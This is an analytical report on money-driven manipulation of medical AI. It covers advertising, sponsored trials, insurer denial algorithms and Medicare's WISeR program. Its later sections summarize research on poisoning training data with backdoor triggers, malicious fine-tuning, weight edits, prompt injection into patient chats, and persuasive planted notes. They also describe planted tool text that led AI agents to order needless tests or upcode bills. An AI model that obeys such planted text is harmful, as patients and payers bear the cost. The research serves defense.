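OpenEvidence states that advertisers "cannot and will never be able to influence" its answers. It says that the system that displays advertisements has no connection to the one that writes answers, and that each advertisement is clearly labeled. If this is accurate, the effect that Omar's team measured could not occur on OpenEvidence. Their experiment didn't include specialist medical tools, so it provides no evidence either way.

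The written policy, dated August 2024, allows "contextual advertising" and "native advertisements", and the company may change the policy at any time at its sole discretion. Contextual advertising normally means choosing an advertisement to match what the user is looking at, and native advertising means making it resemble the surrounding material. A doctor who asks about migraine could therefore get an unbiased answer with an advertisement for a migraine drug next to it. The evidence on free meals gives some reason to expect that this would affect what she prescribes, although nobody has shown that an advertisement on a screen influences prescribing as much as lunch with a sales representative.

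OpenEvidence argues that advertising lets a doctor in a small practice use the same tool as one at a large hospital, for free. A *JAMA* article on advertising in clinical tools partly agrees. According to Populer's summary, the article says subscriptions would avoid some of the risks, but advertising gives access to clinicians whose employers don't subscribe. The article calls for strict limits on choosing advertisements according to the doctor's question, clear labels, and outside oversight. EBSCO, which sells a competing product, cites the same article to argue that medicine had already turned away from drug makers' money in doctors' education. EBSCO would gain if hospitals came to distrust free tools, so its criticism is about as self-interested as OpenEvidence's defense.

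On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any US hospital could build the assistant into its medical records system for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). Advertisers paid for Practice Fusion's software too, and its alerts also reached doctors while they had the patient's record open. Unlike Practice Fusion, OpenEvidence publicly promises to keep sponsors out of its answers. But a hospital that accepts the offer should want to know whether advertisements will appear inside the record, and whether anything in the record will determine which ones.

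### Sponsored research behind an honest answer

Even if advertisements were kept entirely separate from answers, drug makers could still influence the answers through the research behind them. According to Nobes, Sanders and colleagues, in *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, OpenEvidence's sources include the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the JAMA Network, Cochrane's reviews and the main American cancer guidelines. These are some of the best sources in medicine, but they contain many trials that drug makers designed and paid for.

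An assistant can summarize published evidence faithfully and still mislead, because companies don't publish all their trials. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared 74 trials in the FDA's files with what had appeared in journals.

| FDA's judgment | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
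|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

An assistant that searched only the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94 percent, while the FDA had judged 51 percent of the full set positive. The assistant's answer would have been wrong even if it had quoted and linked to every article accurately. US law has since required companies to post the results of many trials, so the gap is probably smaller for newer drugs.

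Ghostwritten reviews would have a similar effect. A human reader might learn from a colleague that the listed author hardly worked on the article, but the assistant can only weigh what the article discloses.

Nobes and colleagues also ask whether the assistant's answers represent all the evidence, since it doesn't have access to every journal, and whether it undervalues studies of ordinary patients outside trials by ranking guidelines, literature reviews and large trials above them. They write for Open Pharma, a group that promotes the open publication of research paid for by drug companies, and some of the studies that might be ranked low would be the industry's own. Still, these are fair questions about any such tool, because whoever sets the ranking affects every answer. *Advertising in AI systems* warns that money could also influence the ranking through what it calls paid visibility,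 where a system features some sources over others for commercial reasons.

Drug makers can answer suspicion of sponsored evidence with a strong argument that it is often the best available. To get a new drug approved, a company has to show that it works, normally by paying for large randomized trials. These may be the only trials when the drug reaches the market. An AI assistant that ignored sponsored research would have almost no evidence about new cancer drugs, and might fall back on small, badly controlled studies. The Cochrane review partly supports this argument, since it found sponsored trials at least as well conducted as others.

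The reply works well for the question of whether a new drug is better than nothing, but less well for the choice between two approved drugs, where advertising swayed the models in Omar's experiment. Drug makers decide which comparisons to pay for, and in the antipsychotic trials those comparisons reliably favored the sponsor. Rather than throw out sponsored trials, which would be a mistake, an assistant could tell the doctor who funded the trial behind a recommendation and whether any independent trial had compared the same drugs.

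### Text written for chatbots to repeat

General-purpose chatbots also draw on the open web, where a company can publish almost anything. Marketers call the work of getting into chatbots' answers generative engine optimization (GEO), after search engine optimization, the older practice of getting websites to the top of search results. Pharmaceutical marketers discuss it openly. In *The invisible influencer*, an article from the marketing group Omnicom Health, Everson (2026) advises companies to ask "Where does our science need to exist to influence what they discover?" The places Everson suggests include scientific publishers, YouTube and professional social networks.

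Everson describes an audit for one client in which eight sources supplied 55 percent of the brand's "earned" citations (the marketing term for mentions a company hasn't bought). If that is typical, a marketer can concentrate on very few sources. But the figure covers a single brand and comes from a company that sells this service.

*Health AI Assistants*, by the consultancy Artefact, appeals more bluntly to drug makers' fears. It warns that a chatbot asked about allergy relief is more likely to suggest "cetirizine 10mg", the active ingredient, than a brand name, "potentially bypassing years of advertising investment in a single response". Artefact presents this as a problem for the brand's owner to solve, though the chatbot's suggestion would often be good advice for the patient, since a generic product with the same ingredient usually costs less.

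In October 2026, Sato, Ueda and colleagues at Osaka Metropolitan University found nearly the opposite, because they asked a different question. They gave five models more than 177,000 invented patients, named the active ingredient in each case, and asked for a specific product containing it. About 5.5 approved products were available on average, yet a single product received 97.5 percent of first choices, according to Wanjek (2026), in *When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots*. The products chosen most often were mostly brand-name drugs that ranked high in Google searches and had their own Wikipedia pages. A chatbot may therefore name the ingredient when asked about a symptom, but a famous brand when asked for a product.

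The products the models favored were expensive. In a simulation, replacing doctors' actual choices with the models' choices raised the yearly cost of the drugs by $55.6 million, roughly eleven times the original total. Instructions to prefer cheap or generic products helped only somewhat.

This pattern doesn't show that anyone steered the models. A drug that doctors have prescribed for 20 years will have a Wikipedia page and plenty of search results even if its maker does nothing, and generic products often have no distinctive name for a model to pick. But the pattern does give marketers a reason to try steering the models, because if online visibility contributes to these recommendations, a company can buy more of it without dealing with an AI developer.

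Planted falsehoods are a more serious possibility than promotion, and the style of the text seems to affect whether models accept them. In research that Omar described to Live Science, models were less likely to accept a false medical claim when it came with a weak argument, such as that a senior clinician endorsed it or that everyone knew it worked. They were more likely to accept false claims written in the language of medical records. Omar's explanation is that models have learned to discount the way people argue online, but not text that sounds clinical. The researchers supplied these claims themselves, so the results don't show how often a chatbot would find a planted page and repeat it. Omar's team has offered its dataset to hospitals and developers to measure how often a model "passes on a lie", according to Genetic Literacy Project's *AI medical advice* (2026).

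A drug maker would have an advantage over most people who plant text because it already employs writers of fluent clinical prose. It also has little need to lie. It can legally publish a truthful article that describes its own drug at length and mentions competitors briefly, and a chatbot may repeat that emphasis along with the facts. Under the substitution test, hidden instructions and poisoned training data are therefore poor choices for a drug maker, at least while ordinary publishing still gets its products into chatbots' answers.

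## Insurers: approval and denial tools run by the party that saves money

Unlike a drug maker, which has to influence software that somebody else runs, an insurer usually runs its own approval software or hires the company that does. It also pays for the treatments that are approved, so it can cut its costs by changing a threshold or a staff target. That change may be lawful, and it doesn't require the insurer to alter an image, plant a document or pay a kickback.

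### From a score to a denial

An approval tool can increase denials without denying any requests itself. EviCore, a company owned by the insurer Cigna, reviews requests for many health plans. In October 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that EviCore's software estimates how likely each request is to be approved. The software approves requests above a threshold and passes the rest to nurses and doctors, who may deny them. Insiders called the adjustable threshold "the dial", and raising it sends more requests to reviewers. EviCore also promised insurers about $3 in lower medical spending for every $1 they paid it. The reporting is based on documents and accounts from former employees, and no court has examined it. EviCore replied that it follows medical evidence and helps patients avoid care they don't need.

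Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a year for a $1,000 scan (these numbers are invented). With the approval threshold at 75 percent, the software approves 8,000 and sends 2,000 to reviewers. Raising the threshold to 95 percent sends them another 3,000. If reviewers deny 15 percent of those additional requests, the insurer denies 450 more scans and saves $450,000, even though the reviewers are no stricter than before.

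Some of those 450 patients didn't need the scan, and an honest insurer might choose the higher threshold to find them. We therefore can't infer an insurer's motive from the number 95 alone.

Other tools predict how long a patient will need care. nH Predict, made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, estimates how many days a patient will spend in a nursing facility by comparing her with a database of about six million others. When the insurer decides that she no longer qualifies, she receives a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage giving the date payment stops. She can leave, appeal, or stay at her own expense. If the tool predicts 14 days for the pneumonia patient, her doctor wants 20, and the facility costs $430 a day, following the prediction saves the insurer about $2,600.

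An accurate prediction can still be a bad cutoff. If 14 days is the median for similar patients, half of them stayed longer, so it matters whether staff treat the prediction as a starting point or as a limit. Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted days, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry, takes this detail from earlier reporting by STAT, a health news site. One percent of 14 days is a little over three hours. If the target applied to an average over many patients, individual stays could still vary, but staff would have to offset long stays with short ones.

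### How much of a denial the insurer keeps

A denial saves nothing if the patient appeals and wins. The insurer's share can be estimated as

*savings kept = value denied × (1 − appeal rate × overturn rate)*

In Medicare Advantage, 12 percent of denials are appealed and 82 percent of those appeals succeed, according to figures PHTI takes from the health research organization KFF. At those rates, the insurer keeps about 90 percent of the value it denies (1 − 0.12 × 0.82). The table shows how this share changes with the appeal rate.

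| Situation | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Savings kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, latest figures | 12% | 82% | 90.2% |
| nH Predict, as alleged in the lawsuit | 0.2% | 90% | 99.8% |
| Hypothetical: half of denials appealed | 50% | 82% | 59.0% |
| Hypothetical: every denial appealed | 100% | 82% | 18.0% |

In the scan example, the insurer would keep about $406,000 of the $450,000. Reviewing 3,000 more requests at $45 each would cost $135,000, so the insurer would gain roughly $271,000 a year from the higher threshold.

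The formula assumes that appealed denials are worth the same as the rest, but they are probably worth more, since few patients would appeal the denial of a cheap test. Even if appealed denials were worth twice the average, the insurer would keep about 80 percent. The formula also leaves out the insurer's savings on treatment that doctors never request because they expect a refusal.

An insurer that loses an appeal normally pays little beyond the treatment it should have covered and the expense of handling the appeal. In the gain test, its penalty is therefore close to zero, whereas a hospital that submits a false bill to Medicare risks triple damages.

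Appeals also don't show how many denials were wrong. Out of 100 denials, 12 lead to an appeal and about 10 of those succeed, so 88 are never challenged. If a quarter of those 88 were wrong, 22 wrong denials would stand, about twice as many as were corrected. The true share could be lower, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, or higher, because very sick people may be unable to.

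### What investigators and courts have established

The main lawsuit over nH Predict began in November 2023. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, had broken his leg and ankle. According to Potter, UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the algorithm in place of doctors, knowing that about 90 percent of appealed denials were overturned and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The widely quoted "90% error rate" for the algorithm comes from this lawsuit and covers only appealed denials.

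UnitedHealth acknowledges using nH Predict for stays in skilled nursing facilities since July 2019 but denies that the tool makes coverage decisions. No court has yet decided who is right. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's March *Order* (2026), the judge had dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them, but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. UnitedHealth had promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The plaintiffs must show that the company broke that promise, but they could win without proving that the denials were medically wrong.

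The March order also requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about the tool's goals, the savings it expected from buying naviHealth to handle this kind of care, and the pay and performance reviews of the staff who recommended how long patients should stay. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the tool's data, rules or source code.

Magistrate Judge Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask the court to treat the case as a class action, and expects it to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue, among other things, that members overpaid for insurance because their premiums covered a review process they never received. UnitedHealth wants to add the defense that courts can't second-guess rates filed with a regulator.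 Humana, which also used naviHealth, faces a similar class action.

The best numbers come from an October 2024 report by the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9 percent of requests for post-acute care (care in a facility after a hospital stay) in 2020 and 22.7 percent in 2022. The Minnesota court cited the report's finding that the denial rate more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

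The increase doesn't prove that the algorithm caused the denials. The Senate's overall rate includes rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, and the court accepted evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either. Denials for skilled nursing facilities, where naviHealth uses the tool, rose about ninefold between 2019 and 2022, according to the Senate staff. That rise fits the allegation better, but naviHealth brought its own staff and procedures as well as its software, and the rates don't show how much each contributed.

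Cigna's PxDx checks claims for care that patients have already received. It compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna covers for the patient's diagnosis, and groups the mismatches for a doctor to deny. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A lawsuit makes a similar allegation, and Cigna was still fighting it in September 2026, according to Potter. Cigna has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool for low-cost tests and doesn't prevent anyone from getting care. A denial after treatment can still leave the patient or doctor with the bill, and whoever edits the list decides which claims no one reads individually.

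### Medicare pays companies for denials

All these insurers save their own money when they deny care. Since January 2026, Medicare has been testing a program in which technology companies keep part of the money they save the government. Medicare's usual claims contractors receive only the cost of their reviews. The program, called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), requires advance approval in traditional Medicare for services such as steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Six companies review the requests, one in each of six states.

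Under CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a company earns money for a denied request and nothing for an approval. To calculate the payment, CMS starts with the average amount Medicare spends on that service in the region, then applies a discount, the company's percentage and an adjustment for quality. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for the program's records, puts the company's share at up to 20 percent of the savings. At that rate, denying a $1,000 procedure would bring in up to $200.

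CMS built in several protections. A licensed clinician must review every denial. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like. The company pays to process each attempt but can earn only one payment per patient and service, and it loses that payment if a resubmission or appeal succeeds. CMS also audits the company's decisions and pays it less if they are inaccurate or late.

The quality adjustment cuts payments for low scores by only 5 to 10 percent, according to records that EFF published in September 2026. A company with 1,000 paid denials would make up for a 10 percent cut by issuing 112 more, as long as those denials stood. CMS can also withhold payment altogether or remove a company from the program. Those penalties could easily outweigh the extra income, but whether they deter companies depends on how often CMS uses them.

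In the first measurement of the program's effect, researchers at Brown University and the University of Minnesota compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months patients received 15 percent fewer steroid injections into the spine than expected, and nearly 20 percent fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, points out that services outside the program did not change significantly, which makes a general decline in those states an unlikely explanation. He also notes that the data include patients outside Medicare. If doctors went on treating those patients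 as before, the drop among Medicare patients was larger than the published figures.

The study doesn't show whether patients lost wasteful care or care they needed. It also counts treatments rather than denials. Coauthor Michael Barnett thinks doctors may be adapting quickly to the new system, which could mean that some have stopped requesting approval.

Two of the program's companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved, according to EFF. CMS wrote to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions". Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS also sent warnings to three other companies, including one with 459 cases waiting for a decision letter. A survey of 16 Washington hospitals found that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get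 within about two weeks. Hospitals lose revenue when approvals slow down, so they have a reason to describe the delays at their worst.

Financial incentives don't explain all of this. About a month before the launch, the Ohio company, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve every request until the software was. This plan went against its financial interest, because approvals earn it nothing. A rushed start probably caused many of the early delays in every state. A denial rate that stayed high after the software worked properly would be better evidence of the payment scheme's effect than these delays.

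The program may not last. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, concluded in May that CMS should have submitted it to Congress first. The Senate voted 46–50 in July against taking up a repeal, but a House committee has approved language that would cut off the program's funding. The current funding law expires on December 11, 2026. The amount of money at stake is also modest so far. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* found that skin substitutes account for most of the spending on the targeted services, and that rising prices drive much of the growth.

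### The insurers' replies

Insurers and their contractors say that clinicians, not software, make the denials. Early figures from Texas, where Cohere Health uses AI to flag requests for clinicians, give this some support. About 62 percent of requests won approval at first and 84 percent after a physician's review, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026). Physicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the first pass had held up, so they were not simply following the software.

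PxDx, if the reporting is right, is the opposite case. A doctor signed every denial, but nobody can read a medical record in 1.2 seconds. Requiring a human signature, as some state laws also do, would not distinguish between the two cases. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers depart from the software and in which direction. Reviewers with a target tied to the software's prediction, like the one Potter describes, have a reason never to depart from it. Even independent reviewers see only the requests that the threshold sends them.

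A second reply is that insurers approve most requests. This is true of Medicare Advantage, where approval rates often exceed 90 percent. But that average includes many routine requests, and UnitedHealthcare denied more than one in five requests for post-acute care in 2022. Denials are also more common in some other kinds of insurance. Insurers on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace, denied 19 percent of in-network claims in 2024, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. That figure isn't directly comparable, because claims are bills submitted after treatment and insurers reject some of them for clerical reasons. A high approval rate also doesn't show whether the denials, which save the insurer money, were justified.

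The strongest reply is that unneeded care wastes money and hurts people. Steroid injections and back surgery carry risks, and unchecked fees can lead doctors to operate unnecessarily, as the Florida dermatologist did thousands of times. In arguing for WISeR, CMS cites an estimate that waste makes up a quarter of US health spending. PHTI cites an estimate that prior authorization reduces medical and drug spending by as much as 5 percent. A plan that approved everything would have to charge higher premiums.

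This justifies having a review, but it doesn't show that any particular threshold is right. The high overturn rate suggests that many of the appealed denials should not have happened. Insurers can fairly answer that some appeals succeed because the doctor sends a missing document, in which case the first decision was reasonable on the evidence available. Settling the matter would require independent clinicians to review a random sample of denials, including those nobody appealed, and someone to track what happened to the patients. Neither the court records nor the first WISeR study includes such a review.

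### Software on both sides

Doctors' offices now use AI to write requests and appeals, which reduces the insurer's financial incentive to deny claims. PHTI puts a provider's cost at $20 to $30 for each submission. If an appeal similarly costs $25 in staff time and succeeds 82 percent of the time, a clinic loses money by contesting the denial of a $30 test, because the expected return is $24.60. If software can draft the appeal for $2, contesting the denial becomes worthwhile. Insurers' savings would shrink most for batch denials of cheap claims, which pay off only while few people challenge them.

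As appeals become easier to file, doctors will also file weaker ones, so the overturn rate should fall. If half of denials led to an appeal and 60 percent of appeals succeeded, the insurer would keep 70 percent of the value it denied, compared with 90 percent now, and would have many more appeals to process. A provider at PHTI's workshop complained that providers have the same problem: "Bots don't get tired of asking questions, so my review queue keeps growing."

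Each kind of software also changes what the other receives. A provider's tool can phrase every request to match the insurer's published criteria, which makes borderline patients look like clear cases. An insurer that notices this may raise its threshold or demand more records, and doctors who still write their own requests then face stricter review too. PHTI has found no evidence yet that this automation lowers the average cost per claim once the cost of the AI is included.

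Sharing information would avoid some of the conflict. Optum Rx, a pharmacy company owned by UnitedHealth, and Cleveland Clinic tested a tool that checks requests for missing information. By their own figures, denials for that reason fell by 68 percent and appeals by 88 percent.

Tools that settle the request during the visit could make steering harder to detect. In PHTI's example, a doctor wants 18 sessions of physical therapy, and the software shows her that 12 would be approved immediately. She may well ask for 12. If the guideline is sound, the patient avoids a delay and loses nothing. If someone at the insurer has set the limit too low, the patient loses six sessions, but the records show an approved request, with no denial to count or appeal.

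### Why an honest-owner assumption fails

Security measures normally protect a system's owner from other people. They check that only authorized staff can change a setting, that the software is the version the owner installed, and that nobody has tampered with the data. An insurer that raises its review threshold to save money passes all these checks, because an authorized employee made the change and the log records it correctly. An accuracy test may find nothing either, because a tool like nH Predict makes the same predictions after managers tell staff to follow them more strictly.

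A threat model built from financial incentives includes the insurer as a possible manipulator. One that starts with outsiders lists doctors who exaggerate and hackers who break in, and treats the insurer as the victim. The incentive-based model also predicts which way the insurer would lean, which isn't always towards denial. Large employers often pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims. This removes the insurer's usual reason to refuse, since the money belongs to the employer. Emerson (2026), in *Kraft Heinz, Ralph Lauren among large employers suing UnitedHealth*, reports that six such employers accuse UnitedHealth of improperly approving claims and charging undisclosed fees, though these allegations are untested. The same approval tool could therefore be too strict for one customer's members and too lenient for another's, so an analyst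 would need to know who pays the claims before deciding which error to look for.

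## Poisoning and hidden instructions: what they cost and who would use them

An insurer or a vendor can steer an AI system through its settings. Someone without that control has to plant text, either in the material the model learns from or in the documents it reads when it answers. Security researchers have made both methods work on medical models in the laboratory, sometimes at very low cost. Whether they threaten a real hospital depends on who could plant the text there and what that person would earn.

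### False medical text in training data

AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025) summarizes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. Replacing 0.001 percent of the tokens (the word fragments a model processes) made a model more harmful, yet it still passed the standard medical benchmarks. In a dataset of 100 billion tokens, that would be a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, which a text generator could produce cheaply.

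Anyone, including a drug maker, can attempt this attack just by publishing web pages that a developer might later collect. False medical claims are already common on the web, so a developer can end up with a poisoned model without anyone planning it. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade report on the experiment, describes a possible filter that checks what a model writes against a knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The filter could catch a false claim about a drug, but it would probably miss a true claim that a drug maker had repeated on hundreds of pages.

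Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether a fixed number of planted documents has less effect on a larger model, which trains on more text. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each document paired a trigger phrase with gibberish, so that a successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce nonsense.

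The attack worked on models of every size tested when 250 documents were planted, but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack's success depended far more on the number of planted documents than on their share of the text.

Making a model produce gibberish would earn money for no one, except perhaps a saboteur. A profitable attack would need a trigger that doctors already type, such as the name of a disease, followed by a plausible answer that favors a product. This is probably harder to plant, because a model reads thousands of honest documents about heart failure, while the made-up trigger phrase had no competing meaning in the clean data. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behavior takes more poisoned documents, and they did not test whether a trigger survives the later training that turns a raw model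 into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

The result is good evidence that poisoning costs less than researchers had assumed, but it doesn't show that anyone could use 250 web pages to change what a commercial chatbot recommends for heart failure.

### Retraining a finished model

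Developers and some hospitals adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, compared fine-tuning attacks with attacks through the prompt. They gave notes from real patients to several models and asked for advice on vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. They first added malicious instructions to the prompt, then separately fine-tuned the models on the bad answers those instructions had produced. The table shows how often GPT-4o made each recommendation.

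| Recommendation | Unaltered | Malicious prompt | Fine-tuned on clean answers | Fine-tuned on poisoned answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| CT scan | 64.2% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 92.0% |
| MRI | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

GPT-4o was no more resistant than GPT-4, and Llama 3.3 was more susceptible than the Llama 2 models. All of these models are now old, so the comparison doesn't measure how safe current products are, but it is a reason not to assume that newer models are safer.

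The poisoned versions of GPT-4o scored about as well as the clean ones on most medical benchmarks. The largest gap was 6.5 points, on the PubMedQA test, for the model trained to recommend dangerous drug combinations. But the three clean models differed from each other by almost as much, so a hospital that tested only the poisoned model would have seen an ordinary score.

Only one of the three goals, getting a model to recommend extra tests, would directly make anyone money. A hospital or imaging center that charges for each scan would earn more if a model recommended an MRI for nearly every patient. Nobody would obviously profit from recommendations of dangerous drug combinations, and people who oppose vaccines mostly do so for reasons other than profit.

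Either attack would have to come from whoever writes the model's standing instructions or controls its fine-tuning, normally the vendor or the hospital itself. That party could just as well write "consider advanced imaging early" into the instructions and defend it as clinical policy.

An outsider could still tamper with the fine-tuning data. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often buy this data from contractors. A drug maker could pay a contractor's clinicians to favor its product, much as it might pay a prescribing doctor. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, needed a large share. Bad recommendations became more common as the poisoned share rose, and for CT scans and X-rays the effect leveled off only at around three-quarters of the examples.

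The two findings probably differ because the attacks had different goals. Souly's team planted a response to a rare trigger, while Yang's team tried to change advice for patients in general, and the clean examples contradicted the changed advice. If so, a few bribed contractors could plant a rare trigger but would struggle to bias everyday prescribing.

Someone who can edit a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can plant false information without tampering with its training examples. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) planted false medical facts by changing 1.1 percent of a model's weights, and the model kept its other abilities. Developers can edit their own models this way. Anyone else can download an open model, alter it and post the result under a helpful name, so hospitals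 have a reason to care where a free medical model came from.

Yang and colleagues also looked for traces of poisoning in the weights. The fine-tuned weights of poisoned models contained larger values than those of clean models, and shrinking these values reduced recommendations for unneeded X-rays from 100 to 72 percent. Shrinking them worked less well against other bad advice, so these results are more useful as a lead for investigators than as a test for poisoning.

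### Instructions slipped into a patient's chat

An attacker can change what a model reads faster than what it has learned. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient asks a chatbot for treatment. Software added hidden text, which sometimes cited invented studies, to the patient's messages to make the chatbot recommend an unsuitable product. They ran each scenario three times on three small commercial models, with and without the hidden text.

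The chatbots gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with hidden text and in 4 of 108 without it. In 75 of the 108 conversations with hidden text, they still gave the recommendation two exchanges later. Claude 3 Haiku refused all three times to recommend thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. The other two models recommended it every time.

The team then tried a refined attack on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in October 2025. It succeeded in 14 of 15 conversations. The sample is small and covers a single scenario, but it shows that leading models were vulnerable at the time, not just cheap ones.

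Nobody would profit from giving thalidomide to a pregnant woman, so red ginseng, a herbal supplement, is a more realistic example of a product someone would promote for money. With the hidden text, the chatbots recommended it in all 45 conversations that tested it, including some with patients who were bleeding or in cancer treatment. Omar's advertising experiment found no clear increase in recommendations for unproven supplements. The models and methods differed, but the contrast suggests that a hidden instruction can influence a model more than a labeled advertisement does.

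The experiment assumes that the attacker controls software between the patient and the model, such as a browser extension or a plug-in. A supplement seller rarely has this control over someone else's chatbot, but it could build its own health-advice app on a commercial model and write the instructions itself. Patients would see the same advice, and the seller would not need to attack anyone's system.

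Developers can close off the route an outsider would need to insert harmful instructions. *Why Trust Your Agent?* (2026) tested a medical application in which a logged-in user could alter browser fields that later became part of the model's prompt. A redesign kept those fields out of the prompt, which blocked attacks through them. This change does not stop an app's own operator from writing a harmful instruction.

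### Notes that persuade instead of command

Hidden text can also arrive in the patient's record. It might come from a clinic that sends a referral letter, a company whose tool writes to the chart, or the hospital's own staff. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* points out that instructions can also be placed in an image, in a file's metadata or in characters people can't see.

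Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested whether a team of AI agents would protect itself by discussing the case. They added one passage arguing for a wrong answer at the end of each record. Between 22 and 61 percent of previously correct answers switched to the attacker's choice, depending on the system and the model. Discussion didn't reliably help. Every agent read the same planted passage, so most of them could make the same mistake and outvote the rest.

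The team then tested seven existing defenses. For the most vulnerable system, the best defense reduced the attack success rate from 61 to 24 percent. Filters worked well against passages that gave the model a command. They did much worse against a note that contained no command to detect but attributed the wrong answer to a consensus of specialists. Even under the defense that worked best against it, the note succeeded in 31 or 44 percent of cases, depending on the model.

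A provider who wants an insurer's AI tool to approve a treatment writes the request and makes money from each approval, so it has both the access and the motive to manipulate the tool. It could hide a command in its paperwork, as some academics have done in their manuscripts to sway AI reviewers. But a hidden command is easy for a filter to catch and hard to defend if the provider is prosecuted. A confident sentence such as "our specialists agree that inpatient care is necessary" is harder for a filter to catch, and doctors write sentences like it every day. Under the substitution test, the provider should choose such a sentence over a hidden command.

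Sakib and colleagues developed a defense that suits this case better. It separates the patient's findings, such as symptoms and test results, from the judgments in the record, then uses a model to check whether the findings support each judgment. It removes unsupported judgments and runs the system again. On multiple-choice questions from US medical licensing exams, the defense cut the attack's success rate to between 4 and 7 percent and left accuracy on clean records almost unchanged.

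The method was less effective on free-text advice. When the researchers tested it on *MPIB* (2026), a set of test cases with unsafe recommendations in retrieved documents, the share of harmful answers fell from 27–33 percent to 12–20 percent. The method also relies on the recorded findings being true. If a provider enters a false oxygen reading, this changes the evidence the model checks against, and the method would presumably fail.

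### Agents that order tests and write bills

An AI agent can order a scan as well as recommend one. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulates workplaces, including a hospital where agents diagnose patients, plan treatment and prepare bills. In the tests most relevant here, the user makes an honest request while a third party plants text in the agent's tools or surroundings. The table gives the share of attacks that achieved their goal.

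| Attacker's goal | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribe an expensive drug | 86.2% | 89.7% | 82.8% | 31.0% |
| Order a high-cost test | 84.6% | 61.5% | 26.9% | 0% |
| Choose high-cost billing | 48.2% | 81.5% | 59.3% | 14.8% |
| Upcode the bill | 20.8% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| Ignore an allergy | 10.0% | 43.3% | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| Order an excessive number of tests | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

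Attacks that aimed to raise costs were the most successful, provided that each step looked reasonable, such as ordering one expensive scan rather than 20 tests for one patient. In one case, a fake hospital policy planted in the description of a test-ordering tool led GPT-5.4 to order an unnecessary colonoscopy and pelvic MRI for a patient with ordinary hemorrhoids. The agent still made the right diagnosis, so a test of diagnostic accuracy would have missed the problem.

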